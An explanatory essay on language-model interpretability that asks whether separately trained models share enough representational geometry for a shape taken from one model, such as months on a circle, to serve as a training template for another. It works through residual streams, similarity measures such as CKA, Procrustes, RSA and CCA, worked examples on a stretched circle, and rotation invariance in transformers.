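# Do language models share enough internal geometry to justify a fixed template taken from one of them?

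## What is a geometric template, and why does it matter whether models converge?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its builders choose the architecture, training data and objective, but not how the trained network encodes what it has learned. Interpretability researchers study this encoding by examining the numbers the network computes between input and output, which often form recognisable shapes. The representations of the twelve month names, for instance, tend to lie around a circle in calendar order.

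A geometric template is a shape that a researcher chooses before training a network, then trains a chosen part of the network's internal state to take. Interpretability researchers usually work in the opposite order, training a network first and looking for shapes in it afterwards. The obvious source of a suitable shape is a network that already has one. Whether that shape will also suit a second network depends on how similar separately trained networks are internally.

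### Activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. GPT-2 small, an early model from OpenAI, has 12 layers, and Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta, has 32. For each token of the input, each layer passes on a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. The vector's length is the same throughout the model, at 768 numbers in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. The vector a network computes at one layer for one input or token is called an activation.

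A transformer layer has two working parts. The attention module moves information between token positions, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the vector they received and leave the old content in place, which is why, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains, researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, write the activation after layer ℓ as a sum:

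h_ℓ = h_0 + (attention_1 + MLP_1) + (attention_2 + MLP_2) + … + (attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the token's vector before any layer has acted on it, and every other term is one module's contribution. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Whatever layer 3 adds is still available to layer 20, unless a layer in between cancels it.

No operation in the residual stream singles out one axis of this vector's space over another, as Barez and colleagues point out. Inside an MLP, by contrast, a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, so the choice of axes matters. One could rotate the whole residual stream space, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and get the same outputs. So there is no reason for coordinate 17 of one model to correspond to coordinate 17 of another, even when the two have the same architecture.

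### How a set of inputs becomes a shape

Suppose someone gives Llama-3.1-8B twelve sentences that differ only in the month they name, and records the activation at the month's token in one layer. This produces a table with 12 rows and 4,096 columns. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) uses this format for any comparison of networks, with N inputs as rows and D coordinates as columns, so that each row is a point in D-dimensional space. The representational geometry of the months is the set of distances and angles among the twelve points.

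The idea is older than language models. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) likewise describes a brain region's response to each stimulus as a point with one coordinate per neuron, and collects the distance between every pair of points in a table. These tables can be compared across two brains without knowing which neuron in one matches which in the other, because the rows and columns are the stimuli, which are the same for both brains. Two language models can be compared in the same way, even if one has vectors of 768 numbers and the other of 4,096.

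When the twelve months are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, two months that are k steps apart on the calendar are 2·sin(15°·k) apart in space. That gives 0.52 for January and February, 1.41 for January and April, and 2 for January and July. The distance table has only six different values for its 66 pairs of months. Rotating the circle, tilting its plane within the larger space, or reflecting it changes none of these distances.

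Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, reported circular representations of months and weekdays in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Each circle lies in a plane within the activation space, leaving the remaining dimensions free for everything else the model encodes at that token. The circles are an emergent structure, meaning that they formed during training although nobody designed the training to produce them.

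*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circular arrangement of the months to the text. How often two months occur near each other depends on the interval between them and hardly at all on where in the year they fall. When a table of co-occurrences has that property, its eigenvectors (the patterns it can be decomposed into) are waves. Simple word-embedding models, which learn from co-occurrence alone, take their coordinates from those eigenvectors. Each month therefore gets a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle a year, and together these trace a circle. The next pair completes two cycles a year, and so on. If co-occurrence fades exponentially with the interval, the amplitude of the n-th pair is proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²π²n²), where a larger σ means slower fading. The predicted curve is therefore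 a circle with ripples in further dimensions, so the flat circle is an idealisation even in theory.

It is also an idealisation because the twelve months give only twelve points, or twelve clusters once the surrounding sentences vary, and the person plotting them draws the line through them. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) makes this objection to the circle of weekdays, arguing that ordinary text does not systematically fill the gaps between one day and the next.

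### What a template fixes, and what it is for

A geometric template is a shape specified in advance that chosen activations are trained or constrained to match. For the months, the shape could be

u(m) = (cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12)), with m running from 1 for January to 12 for December.

This template is two-dimensional, and the designer still has to place it in the network's activation space. The target for month m is c + r·Q·u(m), where c is the centre of the circle, r is its radius, and Q is a matrix that maps the template into the activation space, setting both the plane and the orientation within it. The designer also picks the layer and the token position. During training, a penalty grows with the distance between each month's activations and their target.

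A designer can fix all of this, or fix only u and leave the rest to be learned. A template that fixes everything contains the coordinates of one particular model, while one that fixes only u contains just the relations among the months. Far more networks can satisfy the second kind without being pushed into an arrangement unlike their own.

The purpose of a geometric template is to make a network readable in terms known beforehand. At present, to read a concept from a model, one fits a probe, a direction in activation space along which the concept shows up. To change the model's behaviour, one looks for a steering vector, a direction to add to the activations. Both searches take place after training and must be repeated for each model, and the direction they find may match the model's own encoding poorly. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*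 (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) proposes fixing the direction during training. The method scales each activation z to length one, assigns a direction v to a concept, and adds the penalty 1 − z·v for a small number of labelled examples. The penalty is zero when the two directions coincide. If a concept lies where the designer put it, one can suppress or delete it without a search. This reasoning is meant to carry over to language models, although the test networks are much simpler, small autoencoders (networks that compress an input and reconstruct it) for colours. Fraser and Wielopolski add that networks become harder to reshape as training goes on, and that if only a few concepts are relevant to safety, fixing them should leave the rest of the network free.

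Fraser and Wielopolski fix a direction for a single concept. A template extends this to the relations within a family of concepts. If every model kept its months on a known circle in a known plane, we could read the month from any of them in the same way, by projecting the activation onto the plane and measuring the angle, with 60° meaning February. Months are a convenient test case because everyone agrees on what the right shape would look like, though nobody needs to monitor them in practice.

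### Three uses that need different amounts of agreement

The least demanding use of a template is to sharpen a shape that a model already has. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) do this in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, where they impose idealised circles and a helix on Llama-3.1-8B. They take the ideal shapes from earlier descriptions, fit their orientation to the model's own activations once before training, and then hold that orientation fixed. Because no second model is involved, this use requires only that the description of this one be right.

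Developers may also retrain a model with the same architecture and data from a new random starting point, or train a successor with a slightly different recipe. They can reuse a template only if its shape recurs across runs at a comparable depth. They cannot count on the same orientation, since nothing in the residual stream ties the circle to particular axes. They can fit a new orientation for each copy or meet the stricter requirement of training the copy from the start to adopt the old one.

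Carrying a template into another model family requires much more. The vectors have a different length, so one cannot copy the coordinates. Layer 18 of 32 has no exact counterpart in a model with 12 layers. The training text differs, and the way the model splits words into tokens may differ too. At most, the shape itself could carry over, and only if the second family arranges the same concepts in the same way. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which separately trained models arrive at the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, in which the internal representations themselves approach a common form. A template taken from one family and imposed on another relies on the strong version. If only the weak version holds, the second family may solve the same problems just as well in an encoding that the template does not fit.

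### The argument from convergence to templates

The best-known reason to expect a common form comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), in which Huh, Cheung and colleagues conjecture that neural networks trained on different data, with different objectives, converge on one shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, with images and text as shadows of the same world. Researchers dispute how far the evidence supports the hypothesis, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows.

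One argument for a fixed template is that if models are converging on the same geometry anyway, we may as well write that geometry down and require models to match it. This argument depends on four premises.

1. Separately trained models share a representational geometry.
2. The measures that register this agreement can detect the kind of geometry a template fixes.
3. Models use the shared shape in their computations.
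4. Imposing the shape on a model does little harm to its abilities.

If all four hold, it is reasonable to impose a template taken from one model on another. Any one of them can fail while the others hold, and the sections below review the evidence on each.

Whether two models converge depends on the measure used, because measures differ in what they compare. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates which items are close to which from how far apart they are, two things that the word "geometry" tends to conflate. Suppose the months lie on a circle 2 units across, which is then stretched by half along the line from January to July. Every month keeps the same two nearest neighbours, so a score that counts how many of these neighbours are shared would show perfect agreement between the circle and the resulting ellipse. But January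 and July are now 3 units apart while April and October are still 2 apart, which a circular template does not allow. Two models could therefore agree perfectly on nearest neighbours and still need different templates.

A model may also represent the months as a circle without using that circle to compute. To find the month six months after August, a network could start at August on the circle and move six steps round to February. It could also treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 into February. The months could form a tidy circle at the token "August" in either case, but if a model takes the second route, its addition does not depend on how neat the circle is. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether structure in the representations of Llama-3.1-8B implies structure in its computation. Barez and colleagues also warn that a structure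 researchers have found and can manipulate may be only one of several ways in which a model encodes the concept.

That warning also complicates the premise about harm. A 4,096-dimensional activation space has room for a circle in one plane and a different encoding of the months elsewhere. Training could bring the penalty close to zero without harming the model's abilities because the later layers keep using the other encoding. The template's readout would then be accurate on the training inputs, but an observer would learn little from it about how the model reaches its answers. So little harm to the model's abilities supports a template only if there is also evidence that the model computes with the imposed shape.

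A designer could impose a template even if models did not converge. Fraser and Wielopolski choose their directions themselves and train the network to match them, and one could train a language model to match an invented shape in the same way, with no donor model. The case for the template would then depend entirely on how much it hinders learning and whether the network comes to rely on it. Convergence gives a reason to expect good results on both, since a shape that many networks reach without being trained toward it is less likely to interfere with what they have to learn.

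## What do similarity measures ignore that a template has to fix?

Researchers usually measure the agreement between two networks by applying a formula to their activations on the same inputs, which gives a single number, most often between 0 and 1. Every such formula deliberately ignores some differences between the activations, because the coordinates of two models need not correspond. But a geometric template may fix a property that the formula ignores, and then even a perfect score is no evidence that the template fits.

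### Four levels of agreement

Let X be the table of activations from the first model and Y the table from the second, each with one row per input. X and Y can agree at four levels.

1. The same coordinates. Y = X, number for number.
2. The same shape. Y = s·XQ + b, where Q is a rotation, s is one scaling factor for all directions, and b is a vector added to every row. Angles and ratios of distances survive.
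3. The same shape up to an invertible linear map. Y = XA + b, where A may also stretch and shear. Straight lines stay straight, but a circle can turn into any ellipse.
4. The same neighbours. Every input has the same k nearest inputs in both models, whatever the distances.

Klabunde and colleagues call a similarity measure invariant to a group of transformations, such as all rotations, if applying any member of the group to either table does not change the score. Two tables that differ only by such a transformation therefore get the same score as two identical tables.

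The second level includes the first, and the third includes the second. The fourth does not follow from the third, because stretching a shape can change which points are closest together. Agreement on neighbours does not imply a linear relation either. For example, twelve years spaced along a straight line have the same neighbours as twelve years spaced along a gentle arc, but no linear map can turn the line into the arc.

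The months template placed month m at c + r·Q·u(m). A template that fixes all four ingredients needs agreement at level 1. Level 2 is enough if training can choose the centre, radius, plane and orientation. Agreement at level 3 would only justify requiring a second model's months to lie on some ellipse in calendar order, and agreement at level 4 would only justify requiring each month to lie closest to the months before and after it. A high similarity score therefore supports a template only as specific as the level of agreement the measure can detect.

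*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) also defines similarity relative to the maps that a reader of the representation may apply. Two representations that differ for a reader allowed only a few maps can be identical for a reader allowed more. Someone who may fit a new linear map for each model loses nothing when a circle in one model becomes an ellipse in another. But a template is meant to avoid that refitting, so the change of shape matters to its user.

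### Measures of shape

The formulas below assume centred tables, in which each column's mean has been subtracted, which removes the shift b. The symbol ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries.

The Procrustes distance is what remains after the best possible rotation:

d(X, Y) = min over rotations Q of ‖XQ − Y‖

The distance d has a closed form, d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖\_\*, where ‖·‖\_\* is the sum of a matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches space along its main axes). It also works when the two models have different numbers of coordinates. Dividing each table by its own norm makes the distance ignore uniform scaling as well. The matching similarity score is ‖XᵀY‖\_\* / (‖X‖·‖Y‖), which equals 1 exactly when the two shapes agree at level 2. Generalized shape metrics, a family of distances, build on the same minimisation.

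Linear CKA avoids alignment altogether. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing networks. It starts from the table XXᵀ, which holds the inner product of every pair of inputs, and takes the cosine of the angle between this table and YYᵀ, reading each as one long vector. This simplifies to

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖·‖YᵀY‖)

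Rotation doesn't change inner products and uniform scaling cancels out, so CKA also belongs at level 2. A score of exactly 1 means the two tables of inner products are proportional, so the two shapes are the same. A variant, RBF CKA, replaces the inner product with a function that decays with distance, and its width setting controls how much weight close pairs get.

RSA strings out the dissimilarities of all N(N−1)/2 pairs of inputs into one list per model, then correlates the lists:

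RSA(X, Y) = corr(v(X), v(Y))

RSA's level depends on two choices, the dissimilarity and the type of correlation. With Euclidean distances and ordinary Pearson correlation, RSA ignores rotation, shift, uniform scaling and a constant added to every distance, so it is slightly looser than level 2. RSA as first introduced in neuroscience gets the entries of each table by correlating activations across coordinates. Klabunde and colleagues' overview of invariances shows that this version is not invariant to rotation, because it subtracts each activation's average coordinate, which depends on the axes. Two papers that report "RSA" may therefore use different measures.

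### Measures that allow more

CCA (canonical correlation analysis) looks for a direction in each model's space such that the inputs, projected onto the two directions, correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for a second pair of directions whose projections are uncorrelated with the first, and so on. With ρ₁, ρ₂, … for these correlations and p for the smaller number of coordinates, the score is

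CCA(X, Y) = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ\_p) / p

or the same average with each ρ squared. An invertible linear map changes which directions CCA finds, but not how strongly the projections correlate. CCA therefore belongs at level 3.

Ignoring invertible linear maps can be defended because the next layer's weights can undo any such map, just as they can undo a rotation, leaving the network's outputs unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues argue that stretching still affects training, since gradient descent learns fastest along directions of large variance. Networks trained from different random starting points also develop similar large principal components (the directions along which activations vary most). On that view, the relative variance along different directions is part of what networks share.

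Kornblith and colleagues also prove a more practical limit. When a layer has at least as many coordinates as there are inputs, a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps gives the same score to every representation of full rank. This limit applies to twelve months in 4,096 coordinates. After centring, the twelve activations span at most 11 dimensions, and any two models that fill all 11 get a CCA score of 1, even if the month names are shuffled in one of them. CCA needs either many more inputs than coordinates or a first step that reduces the activations to a few principal components, as in SVCCA, a common variant.

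The mutual nearest-neighbour score compares only who is near whom. With N\_X(i) for the set of input i's k nearest neighbours in the first model and N\_Y(i) for the corresponding set in the second, it is

(1/N) · Σᵢ |N\_X(i) ∩ N\_Y(i)| / k

This score belongs at level 4. You and colleagues also construct distance-aware versions of it.

Ordinal measures keep the order of distances and discard their size. You et al. cite two from Soares et al. (2026), the Triplet and Quadruplet Similarity Indices. A triplet comparison checks whether, say, January is closer to February or to November. A quadruplet comparison checks which of two pairs of inputs is closer together. The simplest ordinal score is the share of these comparisons that have the same result in both models. It stays at 1 under any change that preserves the order, such as squaring every distance. RSA with Spearman's rank correlation uses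 the same information as quadruplets. Ordinal measures fall between levels 2 and 4. Unlike neighbour scores, they also cover distant points, but they do not fix any ratio of distances. Soares et al. formally connected the triplet index to agreement on local neighbours.

### Twelve months on a stretched circle

Suppose model A places the months on a circle of radius 1 according to u(m), with December at 0°, March at 90° and June at 180°. Model B has the same arrangement with the first coordinate multiplied by three, which gives an ellipse 6 units long and 2 wide. Multiplying out the tables gives XᵀX = diag(6, 6), YᵀY = diag(54, 6) and XᵀY = diag(18, 6), where diag lists the diagonal entries of a matrix whose other entries are zero. From these,

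CKA = (18² + 6²) / (√(6² + 6²) · √(54² + 6²)) = 360 / 461 = 0.78

Procrustes similarity = (18 + 6) / (√12 · √60) = 24 / 26.8 = 0.89

CCA gives 1 because model B is a linear map of model A. With k = 2, eight months keep both neighbours and four lose one, so the neighbour score is (8 × 1 + 4 × ½) / 12 = 0.83. January is one of the four. In model A, its nearest months are December and February, each 0.52 away. In model B, February is 1.16 away and November is 1.00 away, so November replaces February. May, July and November also lose one neighbour each.

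The template's user, who reads the month from the angle, gets only December, March, June and September right in model B. February sits at (1.5, 0.87), an angle of 30° instead of 60°, so the user reads it as January. January sits at 11°, so the user reads it as December. The table gives the same calculation for milder stretches, with RSA computed from Euclidean distances and Pearson correlation.

| Stretch of one axis | CCA | Mutual 2-nearest-neighbour | Procrustes similarity | Linear CKA | RSA | Months read correctly from the angle |
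|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 of 12 |
| 1.5 times | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 12 of 12 |
| 2 times | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 of 12 |
| 3 times | 1 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 4 of 12 |

At a stretch of 2, the user misreads a third of the months, but the neighbour score is still perfect. It does not fall until the stretch passes about 2.5. The level 2 measures do fall, but a similarity of 0.95 looks reassuring even though the user here gets four of the twelve months wrong. Klabunde and colleagues warn more generally about misinterpreting similarity scores this way, pointing out that a cosine similarity of 0.95 still corresponds to an angle of 18°.

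Small distortions barely change CKA. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) derives a bound under which CKA falls only with the square of a small perturbation, because the first-order effects cancel. Stretching the circle by 10 per cent lowers CKA by less than 0.005. *POUR* (2025), a paper on making networks forget selected training data, treats this tolerance of mild stretching as an advantage because it keeps the score stable under the randomness of training. It is a drawback for anyone testing a template, who needs to measure the distortion.

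Two representations that differ only by a rotation score 1 on every measure in the table. But if model A's circle is turned by 90°, December sits where the template places March, and the user misreads all twelve months by three places. The measures also ignore reflections, so a model whose months run in reverse order still scores 1. None of these measures works at level 1. Testing a template that fixes the orientation requires computing ‖X − Y‖ directly, without alignment, or trying the readout on the second model.

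### Directions with little variance hardly count

CKA and CCA are more closely related than their formulas suggest. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite both in terms of principal components. Let uᵢ be the pattern of the inputs along the first model's i-th component, scaled to length one, and λᵢ the variance it carries (up to a common factor). Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same for the second model. The squared version of CCA is then

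Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / p

and linear CKA is

Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² · √Σⱼμⱼ²)

CKA is CCA with each pair of components weighted by the product of their variances, so the largest components dominate. CCA gives a component that is mostly noise the same weight as the largest one.

CKA and Procrustes similarity can miss differences that matter for a template, because a template usually occupies a small part of the space. For example, suppose a layer has ten components of variance 10 and two of variance 1, and the plane of those two holds the months. Deleting that plane gives a layer whose CKA with the original is √(1000/1002) = 0.999 and whose Procrustes similarity is 0.990. Two models could therefore score almost 1 on ordinary text even if only one of them has a circle of months.

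Real networks show the same effect. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, an early Google language model, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable once the dissimilarity from the original exceeded that between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. CKA crossed this threshold only after they had deleted 97 per cent of the components, by which point the accuracy of a probe for the sentiment of film reviews had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent, where guessing gives 50. The Procrustes distance crossed it at about 85 per cent of components, with the probe at 70 per cent accuracy, and PWCCA, a version of CCA that gives more weight to important directions, crossed it at about 55 per cent, with the probe at 75.

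PWCCA had the opposite fault. It placed layer 7 of one BERT model further from layer 7 of a second model, trained from a different seed, than from any other layer of the first. Such a measure would show little convergence between retrained copies even if they shared every large structure. Ding and colleagues explain the contrast with a simplified case in which two representations differ only in their singular values. The squared Procrustes distance is then the sum of squared differences between those values. CCA ignores the differences, and CKA depends on products of squared singular values, so the largest ones dominate.

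The level 2 measures constrain one another. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows why RSA and CKA scores usually rise and fall together, and proves that a high linear CKA implies a high Procrustes similarity after scaling, although the choice of inputs can make the scores diverge. Agreement among these measures is therefore weak corroboration. If CKA is high because two models share a few dominant directions, Procrustes similarity will be high for the same reason, and we can learn little from either score about the plane of the months.

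The obvious remedy is to compute the score on the template's own inputs, using sentences that differ only in the month and averaging over many sentences. Most of the remaining variance should then come from the months. Without this step, a low score can be misleading too. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that when one of two otherwise identical representations also carries strong, irrelevant noise, CKA falls to the order of √(k/P) or below, where k is the number of dimensions the shared structure occupies and P is the number of inputs. For a two-dimensional circle and thousands of inputs, the score is close to zero even though both models contain the circle.

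### A few points can decide the score

CKA is also sensitive to a handful of unusual inputs. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compare a set of activations with a copy in which they have moved some of the points a distance c in one direction. As c grows, linear CKA approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖mean of the unmoved points‖² / (mean squared length of all points) · √dim

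Here ρ is the share of points that do not move, the lengths refer to the original centred set, and dim is an effective number of dimensions, which is 2 for the circle. If only December moves outward, CKA falls towards a limit of √2/11, or 0.13. At ten times the radius, CKA is 0.31, although the other eleven months have not moved. Procrustes similarity is 0.59 and the neighbour score is 0.92. Misplacing one month lowers CKA much more than the threefold stretch did, even though the stretch put eight months where the user would misread them.

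Davari and colleagues checked the formula on a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. In the layer before the output, they shifted the representations of one class in a direction that left the boundaries between classes intact. CKA between the original and shifted versions dropped to nearly zero, although a single linear classifier still sorted both with over 90 per cent accuracy. Shifting the representation of just one image out of thousands also lowered the score, but the shift had to be much larger.

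They then trained the network with one penalty that pushed the CKA values between its layers toward a chosen pattern and another that kept its outputs the same. One target pattern was high similarity between all layers, and others were pictures, including a Christmas tree. The CKA values came close to these targets, while the network's accuracy fell from 85.9 per cent to between 85.3 and 85.7. In the high-similarity case, a plot of the last hidden layer showed that training had moved part of a single class, as the theorem describes. So a network trained to raise its CKA with a donor model might do so by moving a few points, without adopting the donor's shape.

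*Contravariance Theory* shows that low scores can also mislead, by constructing pairs of networks that compute the same function but whose CKA tends to zero. Duplicating features is enough to produce such a pair. As with the stretched circle, duplication distorts the shape without adding information, because nine copies of a coordinate contribute as much to every inner product as a single coordinate stretched threefold.

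Klabunde and colleagues note that in language models such as BERT, a few coordinates have a far higher mean and variance than the rest, which distorts cosine similarities. Rescaling each coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1 brought BERT's word similarities closer to human judgements. But rescaling also stretches the shape along the coordinate axes, so a researcher who does it before computing a level 2 score is comparing altered shapes, and the template would have to describe the altered shape too.

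Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures together, including simple ones such as Procrustes. They do not argue for dropping CKA, since many applications never involve these transformations. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* uses null calibration to address a separate problem, which is how high unrelated representations score by chance.

### Testing the measures against known differences

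Kornblith and colleagues tested similarity measures on a case where the right answer is known. They trained ten image networks with the same architecture from different starting points and checked whether each layer was most similar to the layer at the same depth in another network. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3 per cent of the time, linear regression 45.4 per cent, and the two versions of CCA 1.4 and 10.6 per cent. Every measure did reasonably well on transformers, where all layers have the same width, so CCA's failure on the image networks does not carry over directly to language models.

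Matching layers is also a lenient test, because a measure can pass by ranking the right layer first even if the shapes differ a good deal. Ding and colleagues set a harder test using representations that varied in random seed, depth or number of deleted components. They took the most accurate representation as a reference and tested how well each measure's distance from it tracked the loss of accuracy. When components were deleted, the rank correlation was 0.87 for PWCCA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.75 for CKA. Across seeds and depths, with a probe for whether a sentence answers a question, it was 0.88 for CKA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.76 for PWCCA. Procrustes was within 0.02 of the best measure on both tests. But when they varied the seeds of both pretraining and fine-tuning and used accuracy on a stress test of numerical reasoning, no measure's correlation exceeded 0.13.

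*ReSi* (2024), a benchmark covering language, vision and graph networks, includes tests that compare similarity scores with differences in the networks' predictions, and tests that use groups of models built to be alike within a group and different between groups. A survey by Klabunde and colleagues ranks the measures across *ReSi* and earlier tests and finds that none generally stands out. Procrustes' ranking changed considerably depending on how researchers normalised the tables beforehand. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) finds that linear CKA can distinguish two ways of resetting a layer's weights, but predicts the resulting accuracy less well than measures of how much the activations or outputs differ.

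The number of inputs also affects how stable a similarity score is, especially for measures of local structure. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between image models was stable with 10,000 images, but an RBF version focused on close pairs needed 30,000 because it depended more on which images were chosen. A template for the months has only twelve positions to compare, and using more sentences per month makes those positions more precise without adding any.

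These tests examine whether a score tracks accuracy, depth or training history, but not how high it must be before one model's shape can serve as a template for another. The distances left over after Procrustes alignment are more useful than the score for deciding that. In the stretched example, the best-fitting circle has radius 2, and every month lies exactly 1 unit from its place on it. Neighbouring months on that circle are 1.04 units apart, so the template misses each month by almost a whole month's spacing. If only December had moved, there would be one large error and eleven smaller ones, and a designer could look for what is unusual about December before giving up the circle.

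## How can a template be stated without one model's coordinates?

Rotating a model's residual stream and adjusting its weights to match leaves its outputs unchanged. A template that lists a donor model's coordinates can therefore fail to match a network that computes exactly what the donor does. To apply to more than one network, a template has to describe the months by properties that rotation doesn't change. A designer can also allow other changes, but each one weakens the template.

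### Rotating a transformer without changing its outputs

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove this invariance for transformers with root-mean-square normalisation (RMSNorm). RMSNorm is a rescaling step that divides an activation by √((x₁² + … + x²\_D)/D), so that each module reads a vector of standard length. Write activations as rows and let Q be any D × D rotation. The weights then change as follows:

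- the embedding E, which holds each token's starting vector, becomes EQ
- the weights R with which a module reads from the stream become QᵀR
- the weights W with which it writes to the stream become WQ
- the final weights H, which turn the last activation into token scores, become QᵀH

Each token now starts at xQ instead of x. Rotation preserves length, so RMSNorm divides by the same number as before, and the module receives a rotated copy of its old input. The Qᵀ in its reading weights cancels the rotation, so the module computes the same result as before. Its writing weights add that result in rotated coordinates, which keeps the running sum rotated by Q. The same steps repeat in every layer until H removes the rotation.

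RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, which would make it depend on the choice of axes. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that these scales can be merged into the weights that read its output. LayerNorm, an older alternative, subtracts the coordinates' average from each coordinate, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). Ashkboos and colleagues move that subtraction into the neighbouring weights, so their theorem also covers LayerNorm models.

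The invariance doesn't extend to stretching. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) shows that normalisation commutes with rotations but not with invertible matrices in general. For example, doubling the first coordinate increases the length of (3, 4) from 5 to 7.2 but leaves the length of (0, 5) unchanged, so normalisation divides the first vector by a larger number than before and the second by the same number. A fixed weight matrix could correct for this in these two vectors, but not in every direction at once. The usual defence of CCA, that the next layer's weights can undo any invertible linear map, therefore fails for the residual stream as a whole.

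Even the number of coordinates is partly a convention. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) widens a transformer without changing its function by using rectangular matrices with perpendicular, unit-length columns. A circle of months keeps all its distances in the wider space.

Suppose a template fixes the donor's months at their exact places on a circle of radius 1. A random rotation in 4,096 dimensions puts the circle in a plane almost perpendicular to the old one. Even if the penalty ignores where the centre lies, each month is then at a squared distance of about 1² + 1² = 2 from its target. If a network instead puts all twelve months at the centre, each squared distance is only 1, so the penalty is lower for a layer with no information about the month than for a perfect but rotated copy of the donor.

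### Training still favours some axes

This symmetry concerns what a network can compute, but training need not treat all axes alike. Kornblith and colleagues point out that plain gradient descent does treat them alike if the initial weights have no preferred direction, since a fixed rotation of the activations then leaves the distribution of training trajectories unchanged. But developers train most language models with Adam, an optimiser whose steps depend on the axes because it scales the step for each weight by that weight's recent gradients.

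In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. They found that 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer sometimes took extreme values. They measured this with kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far larger than the rest. If every feature pointed in a random direction, the coordinates of an activation would look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but randomly rotating the activations brought it down to almost exactly 3.

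They also rotated a trained model by multiplying a random rotation into its weights. This barely changed the loss, far less than changing the random seed did. Models trained with random rotations between the residual stream and the modules learned as well as the baseline, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was close to 3. So transformers do not need special axes, even though ordinary training produces them.

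Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam was the cause but did not prove it. In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* (2024), Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent. Excess kurtosis (the amount above 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. In *From Attention to Activation* (2024), a variant of Adam that keeps its statistics in a rotated basis nearly eliminates the outliers.

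Large values on some axes would matter more for a template if different models used corresponding axes for the same things. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested this on 12 models with 627 sentences. They paired each coordinate in one model with its most strongly correlated coordinate in another, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. This gap is small, but the models' own axes gave the higher correlation in all 12 pairs of models. In a separate series of Pythia models, the gap grew from about 0.003 before training to 0.014 at the end.

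A template that ignores rotation therefore discards a little information that models share. Copying coordinates would be much worse, since the best rotation de Varda and colleagues found gave far higher correlations than the native axes. Because their procedure could pair any coordinate with any other, even a high score for the native axes would not have meant that coordinate 17 of one model matched coordinate 17 of another.

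### A template as an equivalence class

One can free a template from coordinates by defining it as a shape together with a set of permitted maps. Let T be the table of template points, X the table of activations for the same inputs, and G the set of maps. The template is then the equivalence class of T, meaning every table that some map in G can produce from T. The penalty is the squared distance from X to the nearest member:

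L(X) = min over g in G of ‖X − g(T)‖²

G has to be a group, which means it contains the map that changes nothing, an inverse for each of its maps, and the result of applying any two in sequence. Otherwise, X could match T without T matching X. The right group depends on what the axes mean. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word embeddings whose axes stand for scales such as bright to dark, where it makes no sense to treat rotated versions as equivalent. The residual stream's axes have no such built-in meanings.

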